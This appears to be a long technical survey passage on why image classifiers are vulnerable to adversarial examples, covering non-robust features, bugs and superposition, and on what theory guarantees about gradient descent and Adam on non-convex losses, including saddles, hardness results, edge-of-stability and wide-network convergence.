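In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features are enough to classify images. They chose a wrong class for each training image, searched for a change of at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm to make a standard network predict that class, and relabelled the changed image with it. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled. They chose the wrong class at random in one version of the dataset, and in the other they always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer".

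They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unmodified images with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and birds.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
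| Altered images, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new networks would have learned nothing about real images from them.

The next-class version is the stronger test because a network that learned from the visible content of those images would call cats deer and do worse than guessing. The new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted label to only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to compute the changes, the new network gave the correct label to only 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%. Small changes that mislead a standard network evidently contain useful information that changes computed from a robust network lack.

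This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image altered to mislead one network often misleads another. Networks trained on similar data would pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images. The designs that learned more from these images were more easily misled by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50.

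Torp and colleagues have since tested the account by reversing the gradient steps of adversarial training, which steered face-recognition networks away from robust features and towards fragile ones. The networks stayed accurate, and were more accurate than networks with competing privacy defences. But when an attacker tried to reconstruct the faces used in training, the share of reconstructions that a separate network could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%. This fits the idea that a network can recognise people from patterns that do not look like faces.

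### Features and bugs

*Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, published comments on the paper in August 2019. One concern was that the altered images might contain faint traces of robust features. A change that pushes a cat image towards "ship" could make it slightly more ship-like in ways that a robust classifier would also detect. When the labels are random, even a slight push creates a correlation that a network can learn from.

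Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label images, so robust features may explain a fair part of the 63.3%. It reached only 6.8% after training on the next-class images, which is worse than guessing, so robust features are less likely to explain the next-class result.

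Goh also raised a problem with the definition in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). A robust, useful signal added to a fragile one with no predictive value can count as a useful non-robust feature. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, the original team, agreed that the definition allows this but argued that the next-class experiment rules it out as an explanation. With such a feature, an attack would flip only the fragile part, and the new network would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong label.

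The most important challenge is *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which presents adversarial examples that contain almost no useful features. Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 as the target and ten more from different random starting weights. Each step of the search for a perturbation pushed the target's prediction towards a chosen wrong class while keeping the other ten networks on the correct one. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the resulting examples misled the target into the chosen class 98.6% of the time. They did the same to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for examples from an ordinary gradient attack.

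Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of example:

| Attack used to alter the images | Correct labels on clean images | Shifted labels on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

From the non-transferring examples, the new network learned almost nothing except to associate the visible content with the wrong label. The ordinary attacks produced a weaker version of the original result, and in the ℓ∞ case the network learned more from the visible content than from the fragile features. How strongly a network relies on fragile features therefore depends on how the researchers altered the images.

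Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. The images in the experiment are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was still robust after one pass through the data. But after it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of 10,000 images, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels had forced the network's function to become very steep.

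Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They had claimed that fixing the bugs behind the other examples would not be enough, because fragile features would remain. They also saw support for their view in Nakkiran's result, since the examples that did not transfer were also the ones from which networks learned nothing. This is a reasonable defence of the central claim, but it gives up the stronger reading of the paper's title.

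In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues found that the proportions depend on the perturbation budget. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network, then showed the original and altered images to four others that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted an example as a bug of the first network if the other four networks' answers barely changed. If those answers moved about as far as they would between real images of the two classes, the researchers judged that the attack had altered features of the data. By their loosest threshold, bugs made up 39.6% of successful attacks at 3/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs apparently need smaller changes, while attacks at the usual budget mostly manipulate features.

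Crawford and colleagues also found that the two weaknesses respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that lowers the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights rather than the worst nearby input. It reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average change per value needed to manipulate features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' prediction that removing bugs would leave the fragile features in place.

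### Do fragile features help with other tasks?

A feature that predicts labels may still be useless for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robust and non-robust datasets and trained networks on them without labels, either to match two altered copies of the same image, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier built the same way from the original images.

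On CIFAR-10, the robust dataset preserved at least 79% of the original accuracy under every training method, while the non-robust dataset preserved as little as 31%. The difference was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The robust images preserved 88.0% of the accuracy with labelled training and 86.1% when the network learned by removing noise, compared with 64.5% and 14.1% for the non-robust images. Adversarial examples made for a network trained one way also rarely misled networks trained another way.

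Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. Their results limit the idea that such features are as real as ears or tails, but do not show that the features fail to predict labels. The explanation requires only that they predict labels, because standard training rewards nothing else. The method also favours the conclusion to some extent, because the non-robust dataset preserves features that were useful to a classifier trained on labels.

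They also found, more damagingly for the original experiment, that networks trained on the robust dataset showed little robustness under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget. Crawford and colleagues found the same with a gradient attack. Their network had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits a much larger ℓ2 change than the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used, but this alone cannot explain such a large gap between the two networks.

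Li and colleagues take the gap as evidence that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues instead found that over 90% of the successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the answers of similarly trained networks, which suggests that the network had again learned fragile features. When they used this network to build another "robust" dataset, the images looked like those of the non-robust dataset. A robust feature may consist of many fragile ones, so training a new network on a dataset that contains the robust feature does not guarantee that the network will use it robustly.

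### More features than dimensions

Fragility may also come from how a network stores features. A layer outputs a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. Researchers who study networks' internals often treat each feature as a direction in the space of possible outputs. At most n directions can all be perpendicular in n dimensions, but a network can store more than n features if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition.

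Overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. On an ordinary input few features are active, so the sum is small. An attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading for "dog" by 0.5, though no single feature adds more than 0.005. The arithmetic resembles that of the 10,000 weak values, but these 100 features need not have anything to do with dogs. They only share space with the dog feature.

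In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data leads such a network to store more of them. As superposition increased, the networks generally became more vulnerable, except for a dip when the features arranged themselves in opposite pairs. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Arora et al. (2026) report that vulnerability in toy models more than triples as superposition forms, when changes to the input are limited to a tenth of the average input length.

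Gorton and Lewis also found the reverse effect, that adversarial training reduced superposition. In real networks they could test only this direction, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few features at a time, on ImageNet versions of ResNet-18. The autoencoders worked better on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But the non-robust-feature account could predict the same result, since a network has fewer features to store if adversarial training stops it from using fragile ones.

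*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) presents a task that separates the explanations better. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total, so the researchers can recompute the label after any change to the input. They passed the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, which forced the classes to overlap. With one dimension per class, a network could compute every total exactly, and a change to the input would change its answer only if it also changed the correct label. The adversarial examples in this task therefore come from compression.

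The mathematics also predicts what an attack should look like. To move the answer from class j to class k within an ℓ2 budget, the best change in a linear network is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. If all the class directions were perpendicular, this change would affect only the evidence for j and k. With overlap, it also affects evidence for unrelated classes. Gradient attacks closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.92 to 0.97. The success rate of attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike.

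Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns in image networks to which they had added a narrow layer, and the match was stronger when the layer was narrower. Arora et al. caution that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. They add that the image experiments compare attacks with the overlap between class directions at the end of the network, not with features recovered from inside it. There is therefore good evidence that superposition can cause fragility, but much weaker evidence that it causes most of the fragility in ordinary image networks.

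### What would distinguish the explanations

Under both accounts, adversarial examples should transfer, either because networks learn the same fragile patterns or because they arrange their features in similar ways. Transfer is therefore poor evidence for one account over the other. Gorton and Lewis's account is also consistent with the mislabelled-image experiments. In their view, an attack activates combinations of useful features that interfere with the target, so a new network trained on the altered images can learn something about those features.

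The accounts differ on whether extra dimensions should make a network less fragile. If interference is the cause, giving each feature its own dimension should remove the fragility, even with the same data. Extra dimensions should not help if the cause is weak but useful patterns in the data. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, the most accurate classifier remains fragile however many dimensions it has. Taking the weak patterns out of the data would remove the fragility in that task, but would not protect a network that has to represent strong, unrelated features in too few dimensions.

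The two causes are compatible, and one may increase the other. A network that gains accuracy from thousands of faint patterns has to represent them in a limited number of dimensions, so their directions will overlap. An attack could then reverse some of the patterns and exploit the interference among the rest. To measure how much each cause contributes, researchers would have to vary superposition in a real image network while keeping its data and accuracy fixed. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this.

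## What does theory guarantee about gradient descent on a non-convex loss?

The standard objective permits fragile networks, and many settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well. The path gradient descent takes determines which of them a training run returns. For a non-convex loss, the general theorems guarantee only that the gradient becomes small, and they rest on assumptions that real training often breaks.

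### A network with two weights

The chain of two weights from the first section is about the smallest network with a non-convex loss. It multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the squared loss is

F(a, b) = ½(1 − ab)²

where the factor ½ only tidies the derivatives. The slope is −b(1 − ab) in the direction of a and −a(1 − ab) in the direction of b. Both slopes are zero along the curve ab = 1, where the loss is 0, and at the origin, where it is ½. The origin is a saddle, since the loss falls if a and b grow together and rises if they move in opposite directions. There are no other stationary points, so this loss has no bad local minimum.

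Gradient descent can still fail on it. Write r for the error 1 − ab. A step of size η then acts separately on the sum and the difference of the weights:

new (a + b) = (a + b)(1 + ηr)

new (a − b) = (a − b)(1 − ηr)

If a = −b, the sum a + b stays zero. From (1, −1) with η = 0.1, the weights move to (0.80, −0.80), then to (0.67, −0.67), and on towards the saddle at the origin. The loss falls from 2 towards ½ but never below it. From (1, −0.999), the sum starts at 0.001 and grows by about 10% per step near the saddle. The path eventually turns away from the saddle, and the loss drops below 0.01 after about 85 steps.

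### The basic guarantee

The standard theorem assumes that the curvature of the loss, its second derivative along any direction, never exceeds some number L in size. If g is the gradient at the current weights, a step of size η then changes the loss by at most

−η‖g‖² + ½Lη²‖g‖²

The first term is the drop that a straight slope would give, and the second is the most that curvature can take back. With η = 1/L, the loss falls by at least ‖g‖²/(2L). The total fall over T steps cannot exceed F₀ − F*, the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss, so the gradients cannot all be large. At least one of them satisfies

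‖g‖² ≤ 2L(F₀ − F*)/T

Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, proves a bound of this kind for any fixed step size below 2/L. If the step size exceeds 2/L, the curvature term can outweigh the slope term and the loss may rise.

Suppose a ten-class network starts with equal probabilities for all classes, so its cross-entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and suppose L = 100. After 10,000 steps, the smallest gradient so far has length at most 0.21. Reducing it to 0.01 could take 4.6 million steps, and each further tenfold reduction could take a hundred times as many.

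The bound limits the gradient but not the loss. The run from (1, −1) satisfies it because its gradient shrinks to zero, yet the run ends with the same loss as a network that always outputs 0. The theorem also doesn't imply that the weights converge. The one-weight loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) has no stationary point, and its gradient shrinks only because w grows forever. Weissmann proves that gradient descent stays near a local minimum once it comes close enough, provided no other stationary point lies nearby. That result doesn't apply to the minima of the two-weight network, because they form a continuous curve.

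Stochastic gradients make the guarantee weaker. If the noise in each gradient has variance at most σ² and η is at most 1/L, the average squared gradient over T steps is at most

2(F₀ − F*)/(ηT) + Lησ²

in expectation, as *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) derives. More steps shrink the first term but not the second, because noise keeps jostling the weights. A smaller η shrinks the second term but slows progress. The best compromise makes η proportional to 1/√T, and the bound then falls only as 1/√T. With σ² = 1 and the numbers above, a gradient of length 0.01 could take about 184 billion steps instead of 4.6 million.

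Better algorithms cannot improve these rates in general. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) proves that any method using noisy gradients needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴ in the worst case to bring the gradient down to length ε. With exact gradients the number is proportional to 1/ε², which gradient descent achieves. The proof uses a loss for which each exact gradient reveals at most one new coordinate that matters, and the gradient stays large until the method has found about 1/ε² of them. Noisy gradients reveal the next coordinate only with a probability proportional to ε², which multiplies the number of steps by another 1/ε². For convex losses, noise adds to the number of steps instead of multiplying it.

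These worst cases are artificial, very high-dimensional functions, and nobody has shown that the losses of real networks resemble them. A better guarantee would have to use some property of networks besides limited curvature.

### Avoiding saddles

In the two-weight network, gradient descent converges to the saddle only from starts exactly on the line a = −b, and a random start has zero probability of landing on that line. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result. A saddle is strict if the loss curves downwards in at least one direction there. If the curvature is at most L everywhere and the step is below 1/L, the starts from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle have zero total volume.

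The proof starts near a strict saddle. The nearby points from which gradient descent converges to the saddle lie on a surface with at least one dimension fewer than the whole space, because any displacement along the downward direction grows. This surface has zero volume. A more distant starting point can converge to the saddle only if it reaches the surface after a finite number of steps. When the step size is below 1/L, one step of gradient descent cannot map a region with positive volume onto a set with zero volume. The starting points that reach the surface after any given number of steps therefore have zero volume, and so does their union over all numbers of steps.

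The second part needs a condition on the step size, as an example loss from *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) shows. The loss is θ² when θ is above 2 or below −2, and ½θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 in between. In the outer region the gradient is 2θ, so a step size of 0.5 takes every starting point there to 0, a local maximum where the loss is 8. A step size of 0.25 moves those points halfway towards 0, so they remain spread out.

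Deep ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy have no overall bound L, so the theorem of Lee and colleagues does not cover them. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar filled part of this gap by proving that, for almost every step size, gradient steps do not flatten regions in this way. Their proof covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional or attention layers, with ReLU and many other activation functions, and it allows stochastic steps and changing learning rates. They argue that the loss of such a network is smooth except on a set of zero volume, and that on the smooth part only exceptional points or step sizes can cause flattening.

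Saddle avoidance also requires that the saddles occupy zero volume. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar note that this needs more care to prove for overparameterised networks, and that the existing proofs cover smooth activation functions. Their technique doesn't yet extend to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step of a sequence.

Their own two-weight example shows another way to get stuck. It puts a ReLU after each weight, so the output for an input of 1 is ReLU(b · ReLU(a)). If either weight is negative, the output is 0 and so is the gradient. If the starting signs are random, three starts in four never move. These points are flat ground rather than strict saddles, and they fill a region with volume, so no theorem about strict saddles rules them out. (In a wide network, other units usually still have gradients to follow.)

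Depth can also produce saddles that aren't strict. With three weights in a chain and the loss ½(1 − abc)², every second derivative is zero at the origin, even though the loss falls when all three weights increase together. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016), an earlier version of the avoidance result, explains that some assumption like strictness is unavoidable, because deciding whether a point with degenerate curvature is a local minimum is a hard problem.

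### How long an escape can take

Escaping a saddle eventually may be of little use if it takes longer than the training run. In the two-weight network with η = 0.1, the sum a + b grows by a factor of about 1.1 per step near the saddle, so starting ten times closer to the line a = −b adds about 24 steps to the escape. This delay is mild because a random start is rarely very close to the line.

Delays can compound when a loss has many saddles. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth loss in d dimensions on which gradient descent passes d saddles before it reaches a minimum. It comes closer to each saddle than to the last, so each escape takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took. If the multiple were 2, the thirtieth escape would take over 500 million times as long as the first. The theorem holds for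 ordinary random starting points, drawn either uniformly from a cube or from a Gaussian. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) describes a similar slowdown in only two dimensions.

Adding a small random push whenever the gradient becomes small removes this slowdown. On the loss that Du and colleagues built, gradient descent with these pushes takes about the same time to escape each saddle, and the total time grows only polynomially in d.

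The theorem requires noise in every direction, which the random batches in stochastic gradient descent don't always supply. In the two-weight network, when the weights are on the line a = −b, the gradient from any example points along that line. A stochastic run that starts on the line therefore stays there, whichever examples it draws.

### Proofs for linear networks

A linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them, so it can compute only linear functions. Its loss is still non-convex, and the two-weight network is the simplest case. Researchers study linear networks to isolate this difficulty from most others, but recent proofs still guarantee only convergence to stationary points.

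*Convergence of Gradient Flow for Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (Diederen, Rauhut and Terstiege, 2026) considers linear convolutional networks, which slide short filters along the input. It proves that gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to a stationary point from any start under the squared loss, given a mild condition on the data. The hard part was showing that the weights stay bounded. This is easy in the two-weight network, because gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant and never raises the loss, which keeps ab bounded. Together these facts bound both weights. With many filters, Diederen and colleagues had to treat the filters as coefficients of polynomials to get a comparable result.

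Convergence is even harder to prove when the gradient steps are stochastic. In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026) gave what they believe is the first proof that stochastic gradient descent on deep linear networks converges with probability one to the set of stationary points. Their proof requires adding a penalty on large weights to the squared loss. It also requires step sizes that shrink over time, quickly enough for their squares to have a finite sum but slowly enough for the step sizes themselves to have an infinite sum. Whether convergence holds without the penalty is still an open question.

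The theorem gives no convergence rate and does not rule out saddle points. The penalty also moves the minima, so in the two-weight network the best value of ab is below 1. In experiments with three and four layers, the weights stayed bounded even with step sizes that broke the theorem's conditions, which suggests that the conditions are stricter than necessary.

*Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) gives a stronger result for fully connected linear networks, where ordinary gradient descent essentially reaches a global minimum from almost every start. But no comparably general theorem covers the nonlinear networks that people use.

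### Why no general method can promise the lowest loss

These guarantees are modest partly because finding the lowest loss can be extremely hard. Arjevani and colleagues recall that finding even an approximate global minimum is intractable for general non-convex functions. Complexity theorists have shown that neural networks, despite being a special kind of function, are also hard to optimise in the worst case.

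NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. ∃ℝ, the "existential theory of the reals", contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It includes all of NP, and most experts believe it is larger.

Blum and Rivest (1992), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs one of two values depending on whether its weighted input passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given training set is NP-complete. Their proof allows the number of inputs to grow, so it left open whether training is easy when each example has only a few inputs.

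*Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2024) showed that training ReLU networks with one hidden layer is NP-hard even if every example is a point in the plane. The proof turns a logic puzzle into training data. A network with just enough units can fit these data only by forming long ridges, and the several possible angles of each ridge represent choices in the puzzle. A perfect fit exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

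Because the target loss in this construction is zero, approximating the minimum to within a constant factor is no easier than finding it exactly. An algorithm that guaranteed a loss within, for example, twice the minimum would have to achieve zero loss whenever a perfect fit exists. The exact algorithm that Froese and Hertrich describe as the state of the art takes time that grows as 2ᵏ · n^(dk) for k hidden units, n examples and d inputs. With 10 units, 1,000 examples and 2 inputs, this expression is about 10⁶³.

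A second output makes training harder still. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves that training a two-layer ReLU network with two inputs and two outputs is as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ, whereas the one-output problem is in NP. Some whole-number training sets for the two-output network can be fitted perfectly only if some weights are irrational, which a computer that rounds its numbers cannot represent exactly.

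These theorems don't show that training a typical network is hard. They show that every fast algorithm fails on some training sets (assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms), and the proofs construct those sets deliberately. The theorems also concern finding the exact minimum, whereas engineers are usually satisfied with a low loss. Bertschinger and colleagues note that rounding the weights to a few digits may make the problem easier, though they know of no proof. Training loss also differs from error on new data, so the difficulty of minimising it doesn't directly show how hard it is to learn a useful classifier.

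The most important exception is for large networks. If a two-layer ReLU network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, and no input appears with two different labels, a perfect fit always exists and is easy to construct. The hard cases require networks that are barely large enough to fit the data. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent succeeds in practice because modern networks have more weights than they need, and the proofs that it can reach a global minimum also rely on these extra weights.

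### Curvature that depends on the step size

The basic guarantee assumed a fixed bound on curvature. ReLU networks violate this assumption at their kinks, where the slope jumps. The two-weight network also violates it, even though it has no kinks. At a minimum of F, the curvature is zero along the curve and a² + b² across it. The sharpness, the largest curvature at the current weights, is therefore a² + b², which has no upper limit along the curve.

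*Convex and Non-convex Optimization Under Generalized Smoothness* (2023) weakens the assumption by letting the curvature grow with the length of the gradient, and recovers the 1/ε² rate for exact gradients. The weaker assumption still excludes the two-weight network, whose curvature has no upper limit across the points where the gradient is zero.

Sharpness determines which minima gradient descent can settle in. Near a minimum with sharpness s, each step of size η multiplies a small error by 1 − ηs, so the error shrinks only if η is below 2/s. The weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function with the same loss. But the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1), so the step size must be below 1, and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so it must be below about 0.02. With a step size of 0.05 from (10, 0.11), the product ab goes from 1.1 to 0.6, 2.6, −5.4 and 26, and the weights diverge.

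The theory assumes steps well below 2/s, but *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reports that training drifts up to this limit by itself. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained several kinds of network with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set for every step. The sharpness s rose until it reached 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovered at or just above that value, whichever step size they chose. The loss no longer fell at every step, but it continued to fall over longer periods. A smaller step therefore does not restore the theorem's assumption for long, since the sharpness can rise to meet the new limit.

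The two-weight network offers a partial explanation of why training doesn't simply blow up. Multiplying the two update rules gives

new (a² − b²) = (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²)

Large errors thus make the weights more equal in size, which lowers the sharpness. For example, gradient flow from (3, 0.4) would end at a minimum with a sharpness of 9.06, which is too sharp for gradient descent with a step size of 0.23, where 2/η is 8.70. Gradient descent instead makes the product ab swing from one side of 1 to the other, and the error grows from 0.20 to 0.35 over 11 steps. By then the weights have become more equal, so the swings shrink and the run settles at a sharpness of about 8.2.

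Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that simple products of weights often finish well below 2/η, whereas deep networks usually finish just under it. They constructed a simple function on which gradient descent also finishes just under 2/η, and proved why this happens from starting points in a large region around the function's minima.

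*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2025) derives an equation for the smooth path that real networks follow during training once the oscillations are averaged out. The equation accurately predicts the course of training in the paper's experiments, but its derivation is not a rigorous proof.

Cohen and colleagues report that under stochastic gradient descent the sharpness doesn't level off at any particular value, and that larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar give a small ReLU example in which, for one choice of step size and data, none of the minima that are stable for full-batch descent are stable for stochastic descent. Two runs can therefore fit the same data perfectly and still have to end at different weights because their batch sizes differ.

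### Adam

Most large networks are trained with Adam or a variant of it rather than with plain gradient descent. Adam averages each weight's recent gradients, which is known as momentum, and divides the weight's step by a running estimate of the size of those gradients. Reddi, Kale and Kumar found in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018) that Adam can send a weight to the worst possible value.

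In their example, a single weight must stay between −1 and 1, and it meets a repeating sequence of straight-line losses. Suppose their slopes are 3, −1 and −1. The average slope is positive, so the best value is −1. Suppose also that Adam uses no momentum, and that its running average of squared gradients keeps only a tenth of its old value at each step. Once the sequence has settled into a rhythm, the moves in units of the learning rate are:

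| Method | After slope 3 | After first −1 | After second −1 | Net move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −3.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Adam | −1.05 | +0.76 | +0.97 | +0.68 |
| AMSGrad | −1.05 | +0.35 | +0.35 | −0.35 |

Adam's divisor shrinks the one large, informative gradient and then decays quickly, so the two small gradients outweigh the large one and the weight drifts to +1. AMSGrad, the fix that Reddi and colleagues proposed, never lets the divisor decrease, so the small gradients stay small and the weight moves in the right direction. Every loss in the example is linear, and therefore convex, so non-convexity does not cause the failure.

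With the usual setting, which keeps 99.9% of the old average at each step, Adam also moves the right way on this sequence. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed setting in the normal range, there is a harder sequence on which Adam fails. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification on Update Rules* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the problem is fixed first, unmodified Adam gets close to stationary points as long as it keeps enough of the old average for that problem. This fits with engineers' continued use of the original method, although the guarantee is again about gradients, not the loss.

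### Loss spikes

In large training runs the loss sometimes jumps, which could not happen if the basic theorem's assumptions held. In *PaLM*, Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) describe about 20 such spikes in the training of Google's largest language model at the time. After each spike, they restarted from weights saved about 100 steps before it and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The spikes did not recur when they trained on the same batches from a different saved copy of the weights, so the cause must have involved the weights as well as the data.

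More recently, developers have tried to prevent spikes by limiting the quantities that grow before them. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, traced instability in their runs to attention scores that sometimes became extremely large. These scores set how strongly a model draws on each earlier word. The team shrank the weights responsible whenever a score passed a threshold, and they report training on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) without a spike. They chose the threshold from experience with smaller runs, and no convergence theorem predicts what it should be.

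## When does training provably reach the lowest loss, and would that be enough?

The general guarantees for gradient descent show only that it reaches a point where the gradient is small. Some proofs show that training reaches the lowest possible loss, but most of them require very large networks. Other proofs show that training does not reach the lowest loss when the data cannot be fitted exactly.

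### Why very wide networks reach zero loss

The two-weight chain from the previous section can end at a saddle, where its loss is ½ instead of 0. Combining many such chains removes this danger. Take m pairs of weights, draw each weight from a standard normal distribution, and let the output for an input of 1 be

F = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₘbₘ)/√m

If the target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − F)², gradient flow changes the error r = 1 − F at the rate

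dr/dt = −G · r, where G = (a₁² + b₁² + … + aₘ² + bₘ²)/m

With a single pair, G falls to zero as the weights approach the saddle, so the error stops shrinking. With 10,000 pairs, G starts within a few hundredths of 2. If F starts at 0, the error then falls as e^(−2t). Over the whole run, each aᵢ moves by only about 0.005bᵢ, because the change in F is spread across 10,000 pairs, and G rises by about 0.0001.

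With n training examples, G becomes an n × n matrix. Its entry for two examples is the dot product of two gradients, each giving the effect of the weights on the network's output for one of the examples. Researchers call this matrix the neural tangent kernel. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ, is the slowest rate at which any combination of errors shrinks. If λ stays above some positive number throughout training, then under the squared loss

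size of errors at time t ≤ e^(−λt) · size of errors at the start

The proofs therefore first show that λ is positive at the start of training, which requires that no two training inputs are too alike. They then show that λ stays positive because the weights move so little.

Because the weights barely move, the network's output is almost a linear function of them, and the squared loss of a linear model is convex. The argument avoids non-convexity by keeping training in a region where the loss is nearly convex. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, points out that such a network does not learn meaningful features. Its hidden units still respond to roughly the same random patterns as before training.

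Jakhmola (2025), in *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures*, lists the widths that earlier proofs require. Leaving out constants and other factors, some of them are:

| Network in the proof | Width needed for n examples | Width for n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep, smooth activation | n | 5 × 10⁴ |
| Deep, analytic activation | n⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| One hidden layer, ReLU | n⁶ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
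| Deep, ReLU | n¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁶⁵ |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the widest layers of a ResNet-18 have 512 channels. Even the smallest width in the table is about 100 times the width of those layers.

The required width grows with high powers of n and 1/λ because the proofs use worst-case bounds. In the proof for one hidden layer of m ReLU units, each unit's weights may move by up to about n/(λ√m), but λ is certain to stay positive only if they move by less than about λ/n². The first bound is smaller than the second when m > n⁶/λ⁴. Real networks may need far less width, but the proofs do not explain why networks of ordinary width train well.

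### Infinitely many units that do move

Dividing the sum of the aᵢbᵢ by m instead of √m gives a different limit, called the mean-field limit. Each pair then contributes so little that its weights must move substantially. When m is very large, fitting the target of 1 makes each sum aᵢ + bᵢ grow by about 55% and each difference aᵢ − bᵢ shrink by about 36%, and adding more pairs doesn't make these changes smaller. Whether features change during training therefore depends on the output's scaling as well as the network's design.

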